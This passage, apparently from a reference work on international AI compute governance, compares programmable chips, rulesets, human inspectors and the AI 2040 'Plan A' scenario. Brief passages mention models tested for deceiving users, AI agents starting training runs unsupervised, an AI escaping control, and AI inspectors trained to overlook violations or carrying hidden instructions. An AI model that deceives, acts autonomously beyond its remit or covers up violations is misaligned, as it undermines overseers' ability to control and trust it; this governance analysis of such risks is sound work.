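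IFP proposes a three-year research programme costing about $30 million, roughly the price of a thousand H100s. The money would pay for a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product. The essay argues that public support is necessary because no company has both the skills and the incentives to build the technology in time. Petrie and colleagues hoped that existing pressure from US export controls and from developers' fear of model theft would help. The pressure from export controls now looks weaker than they hoped, because the Chip Security Act would let exporters comply through audits or signed statements and so would create little demand for guarantee processors.

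### Promises that the owner cannot cancel

Receipts show what a company has already done. A binding commitment could also provide evidence of what its chips will do next. The company sets its chips to follow a rule for a fixed period and cannot remove the rule until the period ends. The chips sign a statement, which anyone can check, that the rule is active.

Suppose two developers each fear that the other will soon start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. They could both commit their chips to stay below this limit for six months. Neither would want to go first, so they could take turns, each committing a tenth of its chips at a time. If one stopped, the other would have committed only slightly more of its chips. They could also agree to renew the commitments two months before they expired, so that a missed renewal would give the other developer two months' warning.

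The device needs a trustworthy clock for this, which Petrie and Aarne include among the requirements for a guarantee processor. Without one, an owner could end the commitment immediately by setting the clock forward six months.

A more basic limitation is that the commitment binds particular chips, not the company. Aarne and Petrie point out that a developer willing to break a rule openly could move the work to chips without the device. Binding commitments are therefore most useful when each side has a fairly complete count of the other's chips, or when each mainly wants reassurance about a few very large data centres.

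### Keeping models on approved devices

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, remove its safeguards or train it further. A flexHEG device could encrypt the weights before they leave the device, so that only approved devices can read them. Those devices could require certain safeguards whenever someone uses the model. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. It would extend the agreement beyond how developers train models to how people use them, which most forms of compute governance handle poorly.

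The same technique could make it easier to share AI between countries. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, contrasts it with using a foreign model over the internet, where the supplier can cut off access at any time. Under controlled deployment, a country could run the model privately on its own machines. The supplier could not take the model back, but would know that the country could not retrain it. Dalrymple also suggests making certain models unusable until the developer has shared them with every party to an agreement. Aarne and Petrie think that this would be hard to enforce through hardware without a trusted go-between, and that states would more likely rely on ordinary pressure.

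Protecting weights also requires stronger security than limiting training does. Someone who wants to train a large model in secret has to compromise many devices, but a thief may need to compromise only one to steal a finished model, and new rules cannot undo the theft.

### Checking rules or building them in

States could use the devices in two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the devices only produce evidence, while in a ruleset-based agreement they enforce the rules.

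| | Verification-based | Ruleset-based |
|---|---|---|
| How a state could cheat | Stop providing evidence, or hide chips | Defeat the devices, or make chips without them |
| What happens to smuggled chips | They can do anything | They still follow the rules |
| How others could respond to cheating | Break the same rules immediately | Agree on new rules, or find a way around their own devices |
| Need to track chips | High | Lower in theory, but still necessary at first |

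Verification needs some threat behind it, such as sanctions or a return to unrestricted development. A government could try to avoid these consequences by letting some of its chips "go missing" and moving them to a secret data centre. Since companies do lose some chips, other states might be unable to prove that the loss was deliberate. Aarne and Petrie suggest adding licences, so that a government could show it had stopped authorising the missing chips.

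A verification-based agreement could also collapse suddenly. Each state would still own a great deal of unrestricted computing power, so if one broke the rules, the others could start the forbidden work the same day. A ruleset would slow this down, because a state that wanted to leave would have to manufacture new chips without the device, giving the others time to notice. A ruleset would also appeal to weaker countries because it would give them a lasting say in how stronger ones use AI.

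Supporters of programmable hardware weigh these advantages differently. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that an effective system has to prevent violations, because punishment may come too late if AI causes a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably produce the more stable agreement. They also describe a compromise in which chips block the most dangerous training and developers prove that they have tested other powerful models.

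### One ruleset, step by step

Suppose three approvers, A, B and C, each a major state or a group of states, agree on a ruleset that restricts large training runs. The update system below is the one Aarne and Petrie consider simple and probably workable, but the dispute and the thresholds are invented.

1. The manufacturer stores all three approvers' public keys in every guarantee processor. A, B and C sign the first ruleset, which is valid for three months.
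2. A developer begins training a model. When the run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the devices halt it until the model passes an automated safety test, for example one that looks for attempts to deceive users. The devices run the test themselves and report only whether the model passed.
3. Better algorithms then make models dangerous at a smaller size. A and B sign an update that lowers the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. C expects its companies to lose most from the change and withholds its signature. Every device rejects the update because it needs all three.
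4. The original ruleset is about to expire. If it did, the devices would lock, and C could demand almost anything in return for its signature. To prevent this, a majority of approvers can extend the existing rules. A and B sign a three-month extension, and everyone's chips keep running with the old threshold.

In this example, C can block a stricter rule but cannot shut down its rivals' chips. The disadvantage is that the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are. Adding approvers makes this worse because it raises the chance that one will object.

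States could use majority voting instead. If any three of five votes were enough to approve an update, two states could not stop one they considered reckless or unfair. For instance, the other three could slow down a type of chip used mainly by those two. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the major powers to insist on a veto.

The number of signatures required for an extension also matters. If one were enough, C could publicly agree to a lower threshold and then secretly extend the old rules for chips in a hidden data centre, which could not detect that a newer ruleset existed. Requiring two signatures out of three prevents C from doing this alone, but it allows any two approvers to threaten the third by refusing to extend. A possible remedy for secret extensions is to keep each approver's private key inside a device that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions,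 though nobody has yet worked out the details.

Three months may also be too long in an emergency. Dalrymple wants rules that the approvers can change about every ten minutes, which would let them restrict AI systems during a catastrophe. He proposes sending updates through a one-way link, so that even chips with no outgoing connection could receive them. But fast updates give a great deal of power to whoever can sign them and leave little time to check each update for mistakes.

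Rules that can only become more permissive would be easier to implement, because each update would give owners more freedom and nobody would have to force them to install it. Aarne and Petrie imagine starting this way after a serious AI incident, with a ban on all large computations except those the approvers know to be safe. The approvers could add exceptions as they learned more. This is close to a temporary compute limit with a gradual exit, but it works badly if the danger increases or if the first version has a security flaw that owners prefer not to fix.

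### Rules that a chip cannot check

The safety test in this example would be very hard to build, because it requires a program that can tell dangerous work from safe work, often for technology that even its developers do not fully understand. Deciding whether a model would deceive people, for instance, is much harder than counting operations.

Harmful use is harder still to detect, because whether a use is harmful rarely depends on the computation alone. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches for weaknesses in a computer system. The calculations may be identical whether the system's owner wants to repair the weaknesses or a criminal wants to exploit them. Likewise, a chip that controls a drone could not easily detect whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs. A trusted third party would have to supply the missing context, and it could then decide who was allowed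 to use their chips.

The device might be able to detect a few dangerous activities. For example, it could perhaps recognise some kinds of risky biological data and block their use. It could also confirm that a company was running only an approved model with its safeguards switched on. These checks would make misuse harder, although a determined criminal could look for chips without them.

Hardware seems better suited to reducing the danger of losing control of AI, at least when states can express the rule as a quantity. One suggestion is to require every developer to devote a minimum amount of computing power to supervising each model in use. Developers could choose their own methods, so the device would only need to check how much computing power they used. Companies would have less reason to save money by reducing supervision, but a developer could still meet the requirement with a useless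 method.

Developers might also get around limits on model size. Petrie and colleagues describe a large system made from several smaller models, with each question sent to the model that can answer it best. If the models exchange little data, each device detects only a small model within the limits. Petrie and colleagues think this would weaken the limits without making them useless, because using smaller models should restrict how capable the whole system can be. A regulator could also look for suspicious groups of similar training runs.

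These objections reduce the number of rules that chips could enforce by themselves. They weaken verification less, because developers can share test results or allow a controlled inspection when a device cannot determine compliance automatically. But doing so reveals more information, and the promise of privacy was one of the main reasons for using hardware.

### When only one side escapes

A ruleset could become dangerous if one state found a way around it and the others did not. Suppose C secretly discovered a flaw in the guarantee processor. C could then remove the limits from its own chips and start a large training run while A's and B's chips stayed limited. After A and B discovered the breach, they could not lift the limits with an ordinary update, because an update would need C's signature. They would have to find their own way around the devices, and might lose months to a rival that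 had already prepared.

How serious this is depends on the flaw. If C had to open and modify each chip by hand, it would probably gain an advantage slowly, and the others might catch it early. A software flaw could let it unlock very many chips at once. Ansari notes that putting the checks in one processor makes them easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. If all chips used the same design, states could inspect it more easily, but a flaw in it could affect every chip.

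Dalrymple is optimistic about securing the software. He says a project run from 2013 to 2017 by DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that programmers can write systems with no exploitable bugs by proving mathematically that the code behaves as intended. AI could greatly reduce the work this takes. He is less certain about protecting the hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks, and an agreement would need both kinds of protection.

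Aarne and Petrie think verification would be more stable mainly because A and B could respond immediately if C broke the agreement, since their chips would have no built-in restrictions. They make an exception for a state that could gain a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe within hours of breaking the rules. Even an immediate response would then be too late, and only a ruleset might help. In April 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible.

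### Would either side gain by cheating?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when two rival states would keep their agreement. If both cooperate, each receives a value of 1. If either defects, the other eventually notices and they race to develop AI. The model uses three numbers:

- U is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
- p is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
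- q is the chance that the first state to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. A defector therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe and it wins. Its expected value is U × (1 − p) × q, and cooperation holds if

U × (1 − p) × q < 1.

Suppose U = 1.5 and p = 0.1. If the first defector has a 60% chance of winning, defection is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, which is less than the agreement's value of 1. If the chance is 80%, defection is worth 1.08. Defection is the better choice when q, the first defector's chance of winning, is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74.

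The value of q depends mainly on how quickly the other state detects the breach. If it detects the breach immediately, two equally strong states start the race together and q is close to 0.5. A long secret lead could push q much higher. Good verification hardware would keep that lead short.

Aarne and Petrie chose U = 1.5 as a compromise. A state that mostly wanted to keep what it had would put U near 1, while one that valued each extra piece of territory or wealth equally might put it between 2 and 10. Their value for p comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised this to 10% because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than AI development in general and could also lead to other disasters, such as a war between great powers.

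A government might well be less worried than this. The table shows results for other values, including a case in which losing the race is bad but less bad than extinction.

| U | p | Value of losing | Cooperation holds if q is below | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.74 | Aarne and Petrie |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 | Aarne and Petrie |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.69 | Added for this reference |
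| 2 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.52 | Added for this reference |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.53 | Added for this reference |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Added for this reference |

Reducing the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 3% makes surprisingly little difference. If U stayed at 1.5, cooperation would hold up to q = 0.67 even with no chance of catastrophe, because a fair race would be worth only 0.75 on average, while the agreement guarantees 1. The result therefore depends more on how much states want to win than on how much they fear a catastrophe. If U rises to 2 and p is 0.03, the agreement can survive only if the first defector has almost no advantage.

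The value of losing matters just as much. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to another country than be destroyed by AI. If losing has a value L, the condition becomes

(1 − p) × [U × q + L × (1 − q)] < 1.

With U = 1.5, p = 0.03 and L = 0.5, this simplifies to 0.97 × (0.5 + q) < 1, so q must be below 0.53. A less terrible defeat makes the agreement less stable because the defector risks less by racing. In the last row of the table, q would have to be below 0.35. Two equal states would then prefer to race even if each could detect a breach immediately.

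Aarne and Petrie also misstate how high the danger must be to prevent defection whatever the value of q. They give the threshold as p > 1/U. But in the hardest case, q = 1, their inequality becomes U × (1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/U. The correct threshold is therefore 33%, not 67%, for U = 1.5, and 75%, not 25%, for U = 4. The two formulas agree at U = 2. The mistake does not affect their result of 0.74.

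Persuading a leading country to join an agreement would be harder than keeping two equals in one. With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, a leader that expects an 80% chance of winning would rather race, since racing is worth 1.08. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions that raised the agreement's value above 1.08.

The model treats every breach as complete defection, although a real dispute might begin with a refused inspection or a few missing chips. It assumes that a defector cannot reduce the danger by slowing down once it is far ahead. It also leaves out the possibility that q rises over time if growing stocks of chips shorten the warning of a breach, as in Gan's model of a two-country pause.

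The 0.74 figure is therefore best treated as an illustration. The model gives a clearer reason to prefer verification to a ruleset, because a side that secretly escaped a ruleset could push q close to 1 while the other side's chips remained restricted. It gives no particular reason to prefer chips to human inspectors, who would reduce q by the same amount if they found a breach just as quickly.

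## The case for human inspectors and openness

Hardware that could verify an agreement between rival states is still years away, but people who can read computer logs are available now. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown by sending inspectors into each other's AI companies. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with the same access as employees would be enough for verification within one country, and the essay argues that they would also be enough between rivals.

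### Whole-lab inspection

Under a proposal called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work on site alongside the employees of frontier AI companies and data centres. They could question staff, examine hardware by hand, and read company messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security, but their access would be read-only.

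Companies already collect most of this information. They log experiments to track their computing power, and according to AI Frontiers, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation. Setting up inspection would therefore largely mean giving inspectors accounts on existing systems. Since nobody could read all the logs, inspectors could have AI agents search them and flag suspicious activity for human review.

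To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether any were research into more capable models. They would also monitor how much compute a company spent on running its own models internally, how long AI agents worked without supervision, and whether an AI had started a training run by itself. To enforce a limit on post-training, they would look at which skills the training data was meant to teach and measure how much the model improved. A chip could count the operations in both cases, but could not easily detect whether their purpose was allowed.

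AI Frontiers expects governments to accept so much exposure mainly because they cannot keep these secrets anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards. Spies can bribe or coerce them, and hackers can break in. If one country raced ahead, its rival would probably steal enough to keep up. Each country would also want to inspect the other because an AI system that escaped either country's control could harm both. If one refused inspection, the other could restrict its chip supply or sabotage its training runs, but this might provoke the kind of conflict that an agreement is meant to prevent.

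The essay cites nuclear arms control as a precedent, since American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases and counted warheads for more than two decades. AI inspections could give away more, because an engineer who reads a competitor's training code may be able to copy it, whereas counting warheads does not teach anyone to build one. The nuclear inspections also did not last. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 blog post, notes that the last treaty, New START, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026.

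### What people can detect and chips cannot

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology, either inside the chips or attached to them, and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think the human layers could help to check every part of an agreement, including whether anyone has a hidden data centre. An electrician who worked at an undeclared site can report it even when chip-based checks cannot reveal it.

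Testimony can also support a company that has kept its promises. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections as a verification mechanism because they let employees vouch credibly for their employers' claims.

How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows of a secret training run has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report is

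1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. A government would also choose people it trusted and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower. Interviews have a similar weakness, since they fail if the conspirators lie well. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

Chips are better than people at precise measurement. If a developer used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations when the limit was 10²⁶, few employees might notice, but a secure counter would detect the excess. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the smallest margins of error. But for now, they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers, while the human layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

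People are also useful when a device gives an ambiguous result. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical bug as a deliberate breach. It recommends that both sides agree in advance on a series of investigations, each revealing more than the last, which would continue until they can tell an error from malice. An inspector who can ask the engineer what happened could often settle the question in the first investigation.

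### Plan A and the case for openness

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually known as Plan A, goes further and would make much of AI research public. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what the project recommends.

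In the scenario, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can audit. After about six months without large-scale AI research, they let developers train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which they raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at the level of the most brilliant humans and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

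Plan A does need some new equipment. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the project, says the monitoring technology for data centres would take one to two years to prepare. That seems optimistic. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

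Under the plan, the length of a slowdown matters less than how much safety work happens during it. A long pause with weak AI systems might produce research that does not apply to later ones. A shorter slowdown could achieve more if capable AI systems did much of the safety research and developers could accept safer but less efficient designs. For example, an agreement could require models to reason in readable text, and developers could use more compute to make up for any loss in performance.

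One of Plan A's authors puts the chance of a great future at 20% without a slowdown, 50% with ten years of simple compute caps, and 95% with ten years of a well-run Plan A. On these figures, the slowdown adds 30 percentage points and running it well adds another 45. These are his guesses about his own plan, and 95% looks very high given that he also sees a 50% chance of an international slowdown breaking down or seriously deteriorating within ten years.

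Regulators need to understand a training method to regulate it. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, argues that when research is secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge work for the regulated companies. If research were public, academics and competitors could check the companies' safety claims and look for violations in their logs. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because competitors could copy them immediately.

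The supplement compares several levels of openness. At all three levels below, finished models would go to guarded data centres that serve customers, and American and Chinese auditors could see enough to check compliance with the agreement. The figures are very rough guesses by the plan's authors, who say they are not security experts.

| Level of openness | What outsiders would see | Algorithmic progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
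|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all code and research, but not the models' weights | 67% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved | 47% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers and auditors could not leave the site | 14% | 0% |

The authors recommend the first because they fear bad regulation more than leaks. They accept that it might discourage companies from doing safety research that could embarrass them and that leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose it.

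Inspectors could tell both governments exactly what a company was doing, but the governments might still disagree about whether it was dangerous, so openness would not settle what to ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that countries in the scenario ban a practice when most of them consider it unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

Plan A would also let the world's stock of AI chips keep growing. Algorithms leak easily, so a secret project would benefit from each new one, but it could not copy a data centre. If progress came mainly from adding chips in monitored buildings, secret projects would fall further behind.

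The plan would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, to keep the extra chips from being used in a renewed race if the deal failed. Each country would be unable to defend its chips so close to its rival, but could destroy them before the rival took them. Both would then fall back on smaller, agreed reserves. The plan is ingenious, but it requires each government to put some of its most valuable equipment near its rival, and to destroy that equipment during a crisis, when it would have most reason to keep it.

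### Trade and military secrets

The argument that secrets leak anyway is only partly convincing, because stolen information is often late and incomplete, while inspectors would get current information in full. RAND describes compartmentalisation (letting people see only what they need for their own work) as a core principle for protecting algorithmic discoveries, and whole-lab inspection goes against it.

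AI Frontiers also says little about military work. If a company had defence contracts, full access to its messages could expose plans that have nothing to do with the agreement. Inspectors who saw as much as the head of security would also learn where the company was vulnerable. Friedman notes that each country would have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

Even under total research transparency, models' weights would stay in guarded data centres, and outgoing data from the research sites would be limited to about one megabyte per second. *Introducing Plan A* says that stealing a model over such a connection would take decades. But a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which could be transferred at full speed in 23 days. A thief who hid the data in 1% of the traffic would need a little over six years. Theft would take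 decades only if the model were much larger or the thief could use even less of the connection.

Governments could reduce these risks by keeping defence projects in separate buildings and having inspectors work on company computers that they could not take home. But inspectors would still remember what they had read. The AI Futures Project guesses that 47% of algorithmic progress would leak even under filtered transparency, mostly through people leaving the site.

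### Sites that nobody has declared

Inspectors can watch only the sites they know about. AI Frontiers proposes finding others by comparing chip companies' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, and using satellite images and electricity data as an extra check.

*Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips in this way. Epoch AI, using public documents, could name the owners of only about 78%. Governments could demand customer records that Epoch cannot see, so the higher figure is possible, but no one has yet tested it in practice.

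Even 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 300,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten days at 40% of full speed. An agreement that allowed no run of that size anywhere would therefore fail even if governments found 98.5% of the chips.

Plan A has the easier aim of keeping secret projects well behind the monitored ones. If the declared stock grew to 200 million H100-equivalents while the hidden stock stayed at 300,000, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to 0.15%. *Introducing Plan A* says a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the author who gave the 95% figure puts the risk of a secret project overtaking those under the agreement at about 20%. Open research adds to this risk by giving the secret project most of the new algorithms.

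### When AI does the research

As AI agents take over research, inspectors learn less from interviews and whistleblowers and have far more to read. If a company runs 100,000 agents that each produce 50 pages of logs a day, and an inspector can read 500 pages a day, reading everything would take 10,000 inspectors. Reading a random 1% would take only 100 and would probably reveal a violation that appeared on many pages, but it could easily miss a single important experiment.

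Large training runs are easier to supervise because chips limit their number. A company with a million chips cannot run more than 100 jobs of 10,000 chips each at once, however many AI agents it has, and a modest team could look at all of them. Small experiments that lead to better algorithms are harder to supervise because agents could run thousands of them every day.

AI Frontiers proposes that AI systems do most of the reading. The company could train its own systems to overlook its violations, while systems belonging to the rival might pass on what they read. Each government could choose its own AI inspector and run it inside the company's building, with a human checking everything that leaves. But each side would then have to examine the other's AI system for hidden instructions, which would bring back some of the technical problems that human inspection was supposed to avoid.

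Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections of exported chips effective but expensive, and would reserve them for the riskiest cases. They warn that a cheater could fool remote video checks, which need fewer people, by staging the scene or generating the video with AI. On-site inspections could be more affordable under an agreement on frontier AI than under routine export control, because the agreement would cover far fewer sites.

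### Evaluators inside American companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could show how much access outsiders need and how well they keep secrets. But the evaluators would not be inspectors from a rival state, so the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on their findings. The pledges also do not bind other developers.

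### Inspectors, tracking and programmable hardware compared

The detection times in this table are rough judgements, because none of these methods has yet been tested in an AI agreement between rival states.

| | Human inspectors | Chip tracking | Programmable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Could start soon after governments agree | Already in use for some exports | Years from large-scale use |
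| Secrecy | Poor: inspectors may see code, messages and plans | Good: reveals mainly who has the chips and where | Good in principle: can report only whether a rule was kept |
| Coverage | Everything at sites they can enter; informants may reveal others | Registered chips, but not what they compute | Chips with the device, and rules that a machine can check |
| Speed of detection | Hours to weeks at an open site; months or never at a hidden one | Days if chips report regularly; otherwise at the next audit | Almost immediate on chips with the device; never on others |

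Hardware mechanisms would still need human inspectors. Even monitoring devices added to existing chips would need guards and physical inspections to make sure they were wired correctly, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The inspectors would need to see the cables but not the company's code or messages, so governments might find these inspections much easier to accept.

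## Whether rivals could trust the hardware, and who would control it

Inspectors can confirm that a monitoring device is attached to the right cables, but they can't confirm what the circuits inside it do. Each side therefore has to trust whoever designed and built the device, and that may be its rival. Even if both sides trusted it, someone would have to decide what it permits and who sees its reports.

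### Backdoors and false reports

China's top cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features in its chips could act as backdoors, giving the United States hidden access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies this, as TRT World reported in December 2025. Even if the denial is true, China cannot verify it, because the chips' design is a trade secret.

Open-source software does only a little to help rivals trust the hardware. The program that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool runs on a customer's servers is open source and only reads data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Anyone can check its code for a hidden command to stop a chip, but they can't check the chip itself in the same way. The program also sends its readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, which a Chinese customer would probably not want.

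An agreement to monitor chips needs a design that satisfies both the chips' owner and the party relying on their reports. The owner worries that the chips will leak secrets or that a rival will shut them off, while the other party worries that the reports are false. If China ran American chips, the United States would have little reason to doubt the design, though Chinese engineers might have altered the chips after delivery, and China would worry about leaks. If China ran its own chips, it could worry less about leaks, but the United States would suspect that the designer had included a way to falsify the reports.

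### Three routes to a trusted design

States could review an existing design, create a new one together, or combine components from rival blocs. Aarne and Petrie examine all three options for flexHEGs. They expect an international body to start with a quick "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology and replace it later.

Reviewing an existing design would probably be the fastest and cheapest route. But companies usually design security features to resist much weaker attackers than a government with skilled engineers and physical possession of the chip. The rush to release new chips makes this worse, and customers usually can't judge how secure a chip is. The security features may also be so closely tied to a company's other technology that competitors couldn't copy them separately.

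Open-source projects avoid some of these problems. OpenTitan and Caliptra, for example, publish designs for security hardware, and seL4 is a small operating system core. These projects have little money, but governments could easily give them more.

A published design could still hide a weakness. People have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, although outsiders could read both. Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers to justify every choice in detail, so that reviewers can question any feature that has no clear purpose.

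A very suspicious state might still accept only a new design that its own engineers had helped create. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be especially necessary for the secure enclosure around the chip. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software or a circuit's logic is correct, but the science of physical protection is less mature, and its soundness is harder to prove. But a joint project would be slow, and American and Chinese engineers would have to share security expertise while their governments restrict trade in the chips themselves.

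Pairing components requires less trust between the blocs. Each bloc would design and make one of two guarantee processors to the same specification, and everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. An American processor could not secretly send out Chinese data, because the Chinese processor's output would not match. A Chinese processor also could not approve a forbidden training run by itself. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

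The part that compares the outputs needs protection too. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one enclosure inside another, each from a different bloc. In their hypothetical example, the cost of security rises from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. For a million chips at $30,000 each, the extra 5% would be $1.5 billion, which seems affordable for buyers already spending $30 billion.

Pairing protects secrets better than it protects the owner's ability to use the chip. If any mismatch locks the device, either bloc could disable it whenever it chose by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A device that only produced evidence could avoid this by reporting the mismatch and continuing to run while people investigated. Pairing also wouldn't catch a mistake in the shared specification, because both processors would contain it.

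Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have blocs make each other's guarantee processors, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the other's chips. They favour having states adapt existing software and processor designs, whose logic reviewers can check afterwards, and develop new enclosures together.

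### Overseeing the factories

A factory could still build something other than the agreed design, by accident or on a government's orders. Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of oversight for guarantee processors, which would work roughly like this:

1. An international body locks the manufacturing machines to the agreed design, as far as possible. Making any other chip on them requires its approval.
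2. Cameras and representatives of the major blocs watch the site. Background checks look for staff with links to intelligence agencies.
3. The processors go to randomly chosen laboratories, where someone other than the manufacturer tests every one.
4. Inspectors take a small random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. They try to make them misbehave, check that tampering disables them, and take detailed images of some of the chips to compare with the design.
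5. Each customer receives a random mixture of devices, so that nobody can arrange to buy a whole compromised batch.

If a factory slipped *n* compromised devices into its output, the chance that a sample of one in a thousand would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

A random sample of one device in 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one compromised device if 1,000 are compromised, and over 99% if 5,000 are, but less than 10% if only 100 are. Sampling therefore works well against someone who needs thousands of chips for a secret training run, but badly against theft of a finished model, because the sample would miss a single compromised device 999 times out of 1,000.

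Inspectors might not recognise a compromised device even if it is in their sample. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its intended design as an unsolved research problem.

Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the whole oversight process. They argue that secrecy would achieve little because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know how the process worked anyway. The international body could also reward outside experts, including intelligence agencies, for finding ways to defeat the process. Even if these measures were imperfect, they think attackers would find it easier to tamper with finished devices than to defeat the oversight.

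### Registries and inspections for tampering

Aarne and Petrie expect early devices to need inspections, so they want a registry showing who owns each chip and, ideally, where it is. Inspectors would pick chips at random and look for signs of tampering. The registry would also have to cover chips without the device and the factories and machines that could make more of them.

| What inspectors would visit | What they would check |
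|---|---|
| A flexHEG device | The registered owner still has it, and nobody has tampered with it |
| An AI chip without the device | It is not part of a powerful unregistered cluster |
| A data centre | It contains no unregistered AI clusters |
| A chip factory | It is not producing unregistered AI chips |
| A chipmaking machine | It is in its registered factory, working on its registered production line |

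If a state had tampered with 1,000 of its million chips, inspectors who checked 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided they could recognise the tampering.

The devices could also log when they lost power, which would make it harder to switch one off secretly and open it. Owners would have to explain any gaps, although many would have innocent causes such as repairs and power cuts. Cameras could watch the machines between visits if both sides were satisfied that the pictures revealed nothing about the work. Owners would send broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction, because otherwise a government could declare working chips broken and take them elsewhere.

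Intelligence agencies would look for anything missing from the registry, as they have looked for undeclared nuclear sites. They might investigate possible front companies and unexplained new buildings, or watch AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour. So even an agreement based on hardware would probably involve surveillance of people.

### Proving something or switching it off

How much power a mechanism gives its controllers depends on what it can do, and a device that only produces evidence gives them the least. According to Aarne and Petrie, its owner could always know what a statement would reveal and could refuse to provide it, for example because the request was illegal. A ruleset restricts everyone equally, at least in principle, while an authority that issues licences can shut down a particular owner's chips for almost any reason.

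A region lock, or geofence, gives its controllers less power than a licence does. Whoever runs the landmark servers can decide where chips may work, but cannot disable one company's chips without also disabling its neighbour's.

A party with the right to refuse can still face pressure to accept. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Commercial pressure can also discourage refusal. For example, a foreign cloud provider that refused to install Nvidia's tracking tool would presumably risk losing its supply of chips.

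A firmware update that added a licence check could turn a reporting system into an off-switch. Owners could decline to install it, but might have little choice if they depended on the manufacturer for support. This could become a concern even under a law like the Chip Security Act, which would not direct officials to require kill switches.

Separate hardware can make the difference between monitoring data and blocking it more durable. A network tap that only copies passing data cannot stop it, while the component that a flexHEG places directly in the data's path can. A government that fears a foreign off-switch therefore has good reason to prefer the tap, even though it may reveal less.

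### How the controllers could abuse it

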